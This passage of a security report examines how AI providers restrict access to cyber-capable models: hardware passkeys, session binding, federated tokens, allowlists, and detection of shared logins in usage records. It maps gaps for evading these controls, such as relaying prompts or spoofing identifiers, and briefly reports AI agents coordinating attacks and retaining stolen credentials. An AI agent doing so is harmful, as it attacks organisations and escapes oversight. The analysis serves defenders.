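Device attestation gives the service better evidence that a passkey can't leave its device. When the tester registers a security key, the device sends signed information about its make and model, and the service checks the signature against the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer builds that model so that private keys can't leave it, the service has good reason to believe that this passkey can't either. Unlike the self-attestation in an application form, this proof is cryptographic, but it covers only the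 hardware, so a security key held by a contractor passes the same check.

OpenAI uses device attestation for individual members of Daybreak. Each member needs at least one physical security key with current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard behind passkeys, and OpenAI must be able to verify the key's model at registration. A passkey on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI also names two security keys it currently rejects, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

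OpenAI tightened the rule over several months. In April, its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on a setting that disables password login but accepts software passkeys. In July, Biometric Update reported that members would also need a hardware-backed passkey from September 1. OpenAI still gave that date in August, but its current help page gives existing members until October 1. Members who don't comply go back to standard model access.

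The published rule covers which keys a member registers but doesn't clearly require the physical key for every login. Advanced Account Security requires two login methods, and the second can be an ordinary passkey that works across devices. OpenAI tells members they can keep other passkeys for signing in. If OpenAI accepts these for Daybreak sessions, a member could share a synced passkey without handing over the physical key. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the physical key whenever a member turns Daybreak on.

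Requiring a second method is still sensible, because people lose keys. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, members who lose both methods can use a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. If they have also lost their recovery keys, OpenAI's support staff can't restore access. A strict rule of one device per person would lock out more honest users, possibly during an attack.

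Employees of approved organizations don't face the same hardware rule. Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts, and in April OpenAI said that organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on uses phishing-resistant authentication. An employee might therefore use Daybreak Red with a synced passkey, while an independent researcher needs a physical key for Daybreak Blue. This is reasonable if the employer prevents staff from moving passkeys off company devices. But OpenAI's published condition concerns phishing, and a synced passkey that resists phishing can still be easy to share.

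Anthropic's rules have the same gap. Anthropic will extend its requirement for phishing-resistant login to Defense Access on December 15, but it doesn't say for any tier that the private key must stay on one device. Customers in the upper tiers can use their control over staff devices to stop passkeys from being copied to other devices, if they configure those controls properly.

### Copying the session after the login

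A strong login protects only the moment of logging in. Afterwards, the browser receives a session token, which it usually stores in a small file called a cookie. Someone who copies that token can often skip the password, passkey and PIN.

Criminals already steal browser cookies on a large scale. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that collects cookies from infected computers and sends them to attackers, who trade or sell the access. Malware with enough access can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, so Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent the theft on any operating system.

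Google's answer is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which repeats the challenge and signature throughout the session. At login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip. The website then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove it holds the private key before it gets the next cookie. A thief who copies a cookie can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

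DBSC is new. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced it for Chrome 145, while Google's security blog dated public availability on Windows to Chrome 146 in April 2026, with macOS to follow. Google said in May, in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), that it had turned DBSC on by default for Google Workspace customers who use Chrome on Windows. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft for protected sessions but gives no figure.

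DBSC can protect a ChatGPT or Claude session only if the website supports it as well as the browser. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists device-bound sessions as a requirement of its access program. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting shortens sessions, which limits how long a stolen cookie works, but enterprise-managed accounts can't use it.

Single sign-on creates another gap. The bank's login page might tie its own session to the tester's laptop, but Claude then opens a separate session with a separate cookie. Ackerman and colleagues are working on a way to tie both sessions to the same device key.

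DBSC also does little to stop someone from willingly sharing a login. It normally creates the key pair at login, on whichever computer the person is using. If the tester logs in on a contractor's laptop, DBSC ties the session to that laptop. Much the same would have happened when the NSA employee typed his password at Snowden's computer. Google is developing an option to use a key that the organization already trusts, which would let a website refuse sessions on unfamiliar machines.

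### Tokens that need a signature

Programs can also prove that they hold a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, sets out a standard for this. The standard extends OAuth, a common system in which programs use access tokens instead of passwords.

Under DPoP, the program creates a key pair and signs its request for a token, and the server issues a token that works only with that key pair. The program must then attach a new signed proof to every request. The proof covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. If the signature comes from a different key, the server refuses the request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

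DPoP doesn't require special hardware, so a program may keep its private key in an ordinary file, which someone could copy along with the token. Even when nobody can copy the key, malicious code running inside the program could sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable number that it recently sent, as in the tester's login.

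RFC 8705, an older standard, ties the token to a certificate that the program presents when it opens an encrypted connection. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP partly for cases where such certificates are impractical, such as in browser applications.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes an optional API setting that requires each request to carry a valid certificate in addition to its key or token. OpenAI checks the two independently, so a token isn't tied to a particular certificate. Suppose two of the bank's programs each have a certificate and a token. An outsider who steals only a token can't use it without a certificate, but the second program could use the first one's token with its own certificate.

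OpenAI also doesn't consult issuers' published lists of revoked certificates. If a contractor leaves with a certificate and its private key, the bank can't rely on the issuer's revocation to stop them. It has to change the certificates or filters it has registered with OpenAI. xAI sells a similar certificate check to enterprise customers, according to its *mTLS Authentication*.

### Workload identity federation

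Workload identity federation lets a program log in with an identity it already has, so nobody needs to create an API key for it. Suppose the bank's nightly scanner runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs for software teams. GitHub has a record of which code repository started the scan and can confirm this to Anthropic.

An administrator prepares three things, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*: a record of the outside identity provider to trust, a service account for the scanner, and a rule that connects them. Every night, the login then runs as follows:

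1. GitHub gives the scanner a signed identity token, which states the repository and branch that the code comes from.
2. The scanner sends this token to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks GitHub's signature and compares the statements with the bank's rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token that acts as the service account.

Anthropic made this method generally available on June 17, 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*). OpenAI has a similar system for its API and a beta version for Codex. Anthropic also offers a login command for developers working interactively, so they don't need a permanent key either.

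The trust rule largely determines who can get in. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example rule that accepts only tokens naming one repository and its main branch. A rule can also end in a wildcard, which accepts anything with the same beginning. If the bank's rule accepted every repository under the company's name, any employee who could run code in one of them could reach the restricted model. OpenAI recommends exact matches, but even an exact match identifies only where the program came from, so an engineer who can change the scanner's code can change what it sends to the model.

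Federation also depends on the security of the identity provider that signs the tokens. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret used to obtain those tokens can undermine it. If the bank's scanner runs in a cloud account where an engineer has a permanent password that can request identity tokens, anyone who copies that password can obtain new access tokens for as long as it works. The bank would then still have a permanent credential in its own system, equivalent to the key it removed from Anthropic's.

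A bank can also set up federation and accidentally keep using the old key, because Anthropic's software chooses an API key over federation when the program's settings contain both. The migration is complete only when the team has removed the key from every place that supplies it and then deleted it in the Console.

By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token only once if it carries a unique identifier. A thief who copies the token after the scanner has used it cannot log in with it. If the thief uses it first, the scanner's login fails and the reason appears in the Console. An administrator might notice, although Anthropic says this error usually comes from a program retrying with the same token.

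### How long a copied credential works

Expiry limits the damage from copying a credential, even one that works for anyone who holds it. Suppose an engineer replaces an API key every seven days and someone copies it at a random moment. The time left on the key is equally likely to be anything from zero to seven days, so it works for another 3.5 days on average. If the person first tries it two days later, the chance that it still works is 5/7, or about 71%.

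Anthropic's federated tokens last between one minute and 24 hours. The suggested lifetime in the set-up wizard is 10 minutes, and rules created without the wizard default to one hour. Anthropic's software normally replaces a token two minutes before it expires, so a 10-minute token copied from a running program has between 2 and 10 minutes left, or 6 on average.

| Credential | Average time left when copied | Longest time left |
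|---|---|---|
| API key without an expiry date | Until someone disables it | Until someone disables it |
| Seven-day API key | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 24-hour federated token | About 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One-hour federated token | 31 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10-minute federated token | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

Going from a seven-day key to a 10-minute token therefore cuts the average exposure by a factor of 840. With a 24-hour token, the factor is only about seven. Anthropic's public program rules don't set a maximum below 24 hours, so a customer could comply with the ban on API keys and still leave a copied token working overnight. OpenAI is stricter. Its *Workload identity token exchange* limits access tokens to one hour, and a token always expires no later than the identity token or certificate behind it.

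The average of 3.5 days is probably too low for deliberate sharing, because people don't share keys at random moments. An engineer might send a colleague the new key on the day the old one stops working, which gives the colleague almost the full week. The timing of theft from a laptop or a build server is closer to random.

A seven-day limit would still have helped where nobody revoked the credentials. The first leaked xAI key and the old credentials that GitGuardian found still working would have expired within a week, even if every warning had gone to the wrong person.

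Short credential lifetimes don't help much if an insider keeps supplying new credentials. An engineer could give a friend six months of access by sending a new seven-day key each week, 26 in all. Anthropic emails the creator of a seven-day key a day before it expires, which might remind the engineer to send the next one. Passing on a new token every 10 minutes would be tedious by hand, but the engineer could let the friend use the program that obtains them.

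Short-lived credentials end sharing soon after the insider stops helping. If the engineer leaves the bank or falls out with the friend, a seven-day key stops working within a week and a 10-minute token within 10 minutes.

### Network allowlists

Network allowlists, like the one OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber, check where a request comes from. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a customer can list up to 50 addresses or ranges. The allowlist protects well against strangers who find a key in public code, because they usually can't send requests from the customer's network.

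OpenAI sees only the address from which traffic leaves the customer's network. If 5,000 bank employees connect through the same gateway, they all appear to come from one address, and so does a contractor who uses the bank's remote-access service. A copied key would work for any of them. A range can also be wider than the customer intended; for example, one entry in OpenAI's example format covers 256 addresses.

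The allowlist applies only to API requests, not to browser logins. A project's own list also replaces the organization's list. If the bank's security team limits the whole organization to two addresses, a looser list on the Daybreak project would override that limit.

Allowlists suit fixed servers better than people who travel. An incident responder working from a hotel has to connect through the bank's network first, which might be impossible if that network is under attack. The bank should test a backup route in advance, because a change to the list can take up to 15 minutes.

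### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI applies its strictest device rule to individuals and its strictest network rule to its newest cyber model. Anthropic focuses on eliminating long-lived keys.

| Access | People | Programs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | At least one attested physical security key | No published rule on key lifetime | No allowlist mentioned |
| Daybreak Red, organizations | Single sign-on | Keys from an enabled project | Allowlist by default for GPT-6 Cyber |
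| Defense Access, before December 15 | Multi-factor login | API keys that expire within seven days | No allowlist mentioned |
| Defense Access, from December 15 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login | No API keys | No allowlist mentioned |
| Red Team and Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login on organization-controlled devices | No API keys | Controls on outbound traffic |

The outbound controls in Anthropic's upper tiers limit where the customer's machines can connect. They don't stop someone elsewhere from using a copied token, but Anthropic offers an optional allowlist to prevent that.

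Anthropic's approach probably does more to prevent accidental sharing by engineers, since its customers will soon have no long-lived key to paste into a script. OpenAI's allowlist protects well against outsiders but covers only GPT-6 Cyber by default. Extending the default to every Daybreak Red project would be a fairly easy improvement, because OpenAI already has the necessary controls.

### What device binding can't prevent

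People can lend the device itself. NIST writes, "Any authenticator can be shared by a user who is determined to share it." A team could leave a security key plugged into a shared computer with the PIN on a note beside it. Lending a physical key does inconvenience the owner, who has to do without it. But OpenAI's individual members need two login methods, and a member who bought a second key as a backup could lend one and keep using the other.

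Shared servers have the same weakness as shared service accounts. A certificate or federated identity can prove that a request came from a bank's build server, but every engineer with access to that server can produce the same proof.

Relaying defeats device binding most completely, because an approved user can submit another person's prompts without sharing the secret. The user's own laptop opens the connection and its chip signs the proof, so every check succeeds. DPoP doesn't prevent this, since its signature covers the request's URL and HTTP method but not the prompt. Signing the prompt wouldn't help either, because the approved user would sign the other person's words.

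Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for malicious code that runs inside an approved program and uses its signing key. They see no feasible defense at that level beyond keeping the code out. An insider who wants to relay requests is harder to keep out because the organization chose to give that person access.

A provider could ask for a fresh touch of the security key before especially dangerous requests. This would stop a colleague from using a session the tester left open, but it wouldn't stop the tester from touching the key for someone else. It would also interrupt AI agents running overnight.

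## Finding shared access in usage records

A contractor who borrows a tester's laptop passes every device check, but may use the model at an unusual hour or for an unusual purpose. Anomaly review means searching usage records for such patterns and having people examine the results. Both the provider and the customer can do this. The provider can compare usage across thousands of customers, while the customer knows who is on holiday and who has just received a new laptop.

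Honest users also travel, work late and change projects. They greatly outnumber people who share credentials, so even a test that is rarely wrong about any one user can produce mostly false alerts.

### Signs of a second user

| Signal | Why it suggests sharing | Common innocent cause | Sharing it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping sessions | One person rarely types in two places at once | A second device, or an AI agent running in the background | Colleagues who take turns |
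| Travel too fast to be real | Nobody crosses an ocean in half an hour | A change of network route | People in the same city or on the same company network |
| New network or device | A borrower often uses their own computer | A hotel, a home connection or a replacement laptop | A borrower at the owner's desk |
| Activity round the clock | People sleep | A nightly scan or a long emergency | People who share during the same working hours |
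| Jump in volume | A second person adds work | A new project or new agents | A borrower who sends a few prompts |
| Change in subject or writing style | The borrower has different work and habits | A new assignment or pasted text | A colleague who does similar work |

An alert is much stronger when no single innocent cause explains all the signals. Suppose a bank's security tester is asking about payment software from an office computer while someone using the same login on an unfamiliar laptop asks how to break into a hospital's patient portal. The tester might have bought a laptop and left a session open, but that wouldn't explain the question about the hospital. The bank could look for such cases by comparing the systems named in prompts with a list of systems it has permission to test.

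Most of these tests compare a seat with its own past, so they work best if only the owner used the seat at first. If two analysts have shared a login since the bank created it, their combined habits look normal. A new seat can't be compared this way until it has some history.

Relaying leaves the fewest traces. Only the content is likely to change, and a friend's request about similar software may not stand out.

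### Travel that is too fast

The speed test uses two requests from the same seat:

speed = distance between the locations ÷ time between the requests

New York and London are about 5,570 km apart. If a seat sends a request from New York and another from London 30 minutes later, the implied speed is 5,570 km ÷ 0.5 hours = 11,140 km/h. An airliner cruises at roughly 900 km/h. With a limit of 1,000 km/h, the test would flag any two requests from those cities less than about 5.6 hours apart.

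But the provider gets a location by looking up the request's network address in a database, which shows approximately where the traffic entered the public internet, not necessarily where the person is. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server that may be in another country. If the tester in New York turns on a VPN with a server in London, the seat appears to move to London. The bank's own network can have the same effect if a gateway fails and traffic switches to another office. Hundreds of employees would then seem to move at once, which should make a reviewer suspect the network before the staff.

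A company gateway can also hide sharing. If the tester in New York and a contractor in Singapore both connect through the bank's London gateway, the calculated travel speed is zero. The bank can detect this sharing more easily because its VPN records may show which device connected and from where.

Small location errors can imply impossible speeds when requests are close together in time. If the database misplaces an IP address by 30 km and the next request arrives a minute later, the implied speed is 1,800 km/h. A sensible test therefore ignores short distances and the customer's known gateways, but it then can't detect colleagues in the same city who share a login.

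### Team keys and AI agents

A team can trigger nearly every signal while using an API key as intended. If six approved engineers in two countries use the same project key, as OpenAI permits, their requests overlap, come from places far apart and differ in style. A nightly scan adds activity while the engineers sleep, and if it runs on rented cloud servers, it may also use a new network address each time.

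AI agents can make a login used by only one person look shared. A tester who starts 20 agents before going home may generate more requests overnight than in the previous month, and the agents may write many of the prompts. An attacker's traffic can look similar. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

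It is therefore more useful to compare a key's activity with the job the customer created it for than to count the people behind it. If the bank's scanner always sends code from three repositories between 1 and 3 a.m., a conversation at noon on the same key stands out. This works only if each program has its own key or service account, because a key that serves the whole department has such varied traffic that almost nothing looks unusual.

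### Identifiers attached to requests

A customer can help the provider separate users by attaching a label to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* calls this label a safety identifier, a string unique to each user. OpenAI advises customers to create it by hashing the username or email address, which turns the same input into the same scrambled string every time. If 30 engineers use the bank's scanner, OpenAI can then see 30 separate histories without receiving anyone's name. If one history looks suspicious, the bank can match its string to an engineer.

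Customers can send a session ID for people who haven't logged in, which links requests within a session but not across a person's separate sessions. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, identifiers also don't carry over between APIs, so an engineer who adds them to one part of a program may leave another part unlabeled.

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer's traffic exceeds the company's thresholds for suspicious cyber activity and has no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke model access for the whole organization. If the customer sends a unique identifier for each user, OpenAI may instead cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

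Intermediaries can also make many users look like one. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, warns in *User tracking* that requests without a user identifier share one account-level identity. A provider can then block everyone on the account because of one person's violation.

An identifier is only as reliable as the program that sends it. If the bank sends the same string for all 30 engineers, their usage looks like one very active person's, and blocking that identifier blocks all of them. If it sends a new string with every request, the identifiers can't be used to link one engineer's requests. An engineer who holds the key could also send a colleague's identifier and make the colleague look responsible.

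A false identifier can do lasting harm. In its general safety checks, which currently focus on biology and chemistry, OpenAI blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation and can't currently unblock it. The bank can reduce the risk of impersonation by having its server add the identifier after single sign-on and keeping the key from engineers. But if an engineer lends a colleague the login, the server will still attach the engineer's identifier to the colleague's requests.

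### Experiments in telling users apart

Researchers studied how to detect a second person on an account long before chatbots. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected 15,000 Unix commands from each of 50 users. They kept each user's first 5,000 commands for training, then inserted blocks of 100 commands from other people into some of the later data. Of the six methods they compared, the most sensitive caught 69.3% of the inserted blocks but flagged 6.7% of the genuine ones. The method with the fewest false alarms caught 39.4% of the inserted blocks and flagged 1.4% of the genuine ones.

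Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, did better on the same data with a method that compared how often each command appeared in the owner's history and in other people's. It caught 61.5% of the command blocks that came from other people and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the owner's own.

These error rates are per block. If the 1.3% rate applied independently to each block, an honest user would have a 1 − 0.987^100, or about 73%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm over 100 blocks. A provider that tests every session could therefore suspect most of its active users at some point.

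Typing rhythm can also distinguish people. In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics*, Killourhy and Maxion (2009) had 51 people type the same ten-character password 400 times each. They tested 14 methods based on how long people held each key and how quickly they moved to the next. The best had an equal error rate of 9.6%, meaning that at one setting it missed 9.6% of impostors and rejected the real user equally often. A website could measure typing in a browser, but this wouldn't help with pasted prompts or prompts sent by programs through an API.

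Language models have made it easier to connect texts by the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts identity clues from a person's writing, searches for similar profiles and then compares the best candidates. In one test, the system matched the earlier and later parts of Reddit users' histories. Across the tests, it found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. An agent with internet access also identified some people from transcripts of their interviews with an AI system.

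The method would probably be less accurate on prompts to a restricted model. Reddit users mention their hobbies, hometowns and opinions, whereas a security prompt may contain little except code and an error message. Members of one team also work on the same systems and use the same vocabulary, so the people most likely to borrow a login are the hardest to distinguish from its owner. Comparing writing would require the provider or employer to profile all staff, which seems hard to justify for catching an occasional borrowed login.

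### Anthropic's search for coordinated accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described a much larger case of misuse. Anthropic found that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of nearly 700 each. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

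Anthropic connected the accounts through their network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Repeated prompts also helped Anthropic link accounts, because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

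Only part of this applies to a shared account. Anthropic was looking for one organization using many accounts, whereas here several people use the same one. Network addresses and request metadata could help in both cases. But a bank's employees normally share a payment method, and its agents may send similar requests at the same time, so these signs of coordination are ordinary inside an approved organization. A contractor who sends ten prompts through someone else's account also leaves no pattern across hundreds of accounts.

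The operators of these accounts also tried to hide their activity. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An unvetted user inside the bank is similarly hidden without trying, because their requests are mixed with those of approved staff.

Anthropic reported high confidence in its conclusions but published no false alarm rate, and it can't know how many campaigns it missed. Its results are good evidence that a provider can find large, repetitive operations, but they don't show how often it would notice a lent login. Anthropic strengthened verification for security research programs, which it listed among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

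Later disclosures add little about restricted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, and it was another attempt at copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

### Why most alerts can be false

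Suppose a provider has 15,000 seats, 30 of which are shared, and uses a test that detects 90% of shared seats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test finds 27 shared seats (30 × 0.9) and flags about 150 unshared ones (14,970 × 0.01). Only 27 of the 177 alerts, or about 15%, identify shared seats.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of seats that are shared, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

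share of alerts that are real = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Shared seats flagged | Honest seats flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 27 | 150 | 15% |
| 100% | 1% | 30 | 150 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27 | 15 | 64% |
| 61.5% | 1.3% | 18 | 195 | 9% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises the share of alerts that are real from 15% to 64%, while even perfect detection barely raises it. The last row uses Maxion and Townsend's error rates and assumes the provider tests one block of activity per seat.

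Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a system produces a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only about 10 other records, or one in 100,000. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve.

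Requiring two signals before raising an alert can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two tests each catch 90% of shared seats and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both would flag 81% of shared seats and 0.01% of honest ones, which gives about 24 true alerts and one or two false ones. In practice, the errors often have the same cause. Turning on a VPN can trigger both the speed test and the new-network test, so the second alert may add almost no evidence of sharing.

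The provider should also match its response to the strength of the evidence. If it suspended every flagged seat in the first example, it would cut off about 150 honest users to stop 27 cases of sharing. It could instead ask all 177 users to log in again, which would take each of them less than a minute. That would stop many thieves and anyone using a session the owner had left open, but not a borrower the owner is willing to help.

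The true number of shared seats could be much higher than 30, and surveys of password sharing at work make it unwise to assume that sharing is rare. If 1,500 of the 15,000 seats were shared, the test with a 1% false-alarm rate would find 1,350 of them and flag 135 unshared seats, so about 91% of its alerts would be real. But the provider might then find so many harmless cases between colleagues that it had little time for the few involving outsiders.

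### Reviewing an alert

Suppose an alert indicates that the tester's seat was used in New York and then in London 30 minutes later. The reviewer should first preserve the relevant records, then check whether the bank's VPN explains the change. The bank's login records may show which device opened each session. If both sessions came from the tester's laptop, the alert is probably false. If the second came from a computer the bank doesn't own, the reviewer should look at what the person asked the model to do.

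The next step is usually to ask the tester. A neutral question such as "Do you recognize this session?" is better than an accusation, because most alerts may be false and an honest answer is useful even when the alert is real. If the tester doesn't recognize the session, someone may have stolen the login, and the bank should end every session on that login at once. If the tester lent the login to a colleague during an emergency, the bank can give the colleague proper access. But if the prompts suggest an attack on someone else's system, the bank should cut off access before asking.

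The bank should suspend the smallest part of its access that covers the problem. For a personal login, that is one seat. For a shared key, it may have to revoke the key and stop every program that uses it. Suspending a workspace makes sense when the reviewer can't tell which of its credentials leaked. The provider may suspend the whole organization under its contract. That should be a last resort unless the administrators themselves seem responsible or the customer won't cooperate.

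OpenAI's automated cyber checks look for suspicious security work rather than sharing, so a contractor who runs an ordinary scan with a borrowed key might never trigger them. When the checks do limit access, the limit lasts seven days, though the customer can ask support to lift it sooner. A bank without safety identifiers could lose the model for a week because of one unidentified user, possibly while responding to an attack.

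When an approved customer thinks it received an error by mistake, OpenAI asks for the request ID, the time and a short, redacted description of the task. It tells customers not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them through an approved channel. This protects the customer's clients, but OpenAI may have to judge the customer's explanation without seeing the strongest evidence for it.

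### Retention settings and cloud platforms

Much of this review requires stored prompts. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. An automated check can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody at OpenAI can later compare the subject or style of a seat's prompts. Records of the credential, time and network address could still reveal impossible travel, but not relaying.

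Looking at requests one at a time also misses patterns that develop slowly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for the company's 30-day retention rule, which took effect on June 9, 2026. The rule overrides earlier promises of zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business.

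By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. So if a contractor borrows a login every two months, the reviewers may never have records of two visits to compare.

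Both companies have since developed systems that connect requests without letting their staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing in August. In this system, automated tools examine related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI now generally requires the system for Daybreak API projects with zero data retention.

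Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these systems also check for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, which the company considers hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic doesn't mention employees who lend their logins, though some of the same signals would apply.

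| Arrangement | Search across requests | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Yes | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes, automated | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero retention alone | No | The customer, if it kept a copy |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Yes, automated | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

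Alerts in Anthropic's system arrive as "Safety Cases", which contain no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load a case into its usual security alert software, then look up the conversation in its own storage. The team is likely to recognize harmless explanations, such as a colleague's new laptop or a planned test. But if the person who lent the login also handles the alerts, they may be able to dismiss the case, and Anthropic's staff can't read the conversation to check. Customers should send alerts to someone outside the team that uses the model.

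Cloud platforms split the evidence among more companies. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, Pogorelec reports. No one at the cloud company or Anthropic can read the conversations. Anthropic also describes a set-up for Cyber Verification Program customers on Google Cloud's Agent Platform, in which the customer turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

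This division could hide a contractor who borrows access from two customers. Suppose the contractor uses one bank's Claude account directly and another bank's account through Bedrock, from the same laptop on the same evening. Anthropic may see the first requests and Amazon the second. Each set could look normal, and neither company would notice the overlap unless they compared network addresses or other technical records.

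## What approving an organization does not show about its people

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had approved every organization with access to Mythos 5, but it couldn't tell at short notice which of their employees were foreign nationals. It switched both models off for everyone.

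### The June 2026 export order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The US government's order to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the models' release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) put the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

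Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This was true even for Mythos 5, which, unlike Fable 5, was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners rather than the general public. Anthropic had chosen those partners itself and still couldn't tell which of their staff were foreign nationals.

The partners could probably have done so, since US employers have to check that new hires are allowed to work in the country. But Anthropic would have needed complete lists from all of them on a Friday evening, and one missed name could have violated the order. So the shutdown is good evidence of what Anthropic could look up immediately, but not of what it could have learned in a week.

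Anthropic could still sort its customers by organization. The order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview, which roughly 200 organizations had. In *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) reported that some of them kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Cisco has staff in many countries, so its continued access can't have depended on each user's nationality.

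The government also returned to deciding access by organization. On June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the entities on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

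For those few days, a foreign analyst's access depended on their employer. An analyst who moved from a listed bank to an unlisted one would have lost permission, although nothing else about the analyst had changed. A foreign freelancer at a listed bank might not have had permission, because the exemption covered employees. The government seems to have relied on trusted employers to control their staff instead of checking each person, but it hasn't explained why that was enough.

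The order also raised the possible penalty for sharing a login. Under a long-standing US rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, but it treated remote use of these two models as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that reading, an American engineer who lent a login to a foreign colleague in the same US office might have made an illegal export. That reading is disputed, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

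### Identity checks after the order

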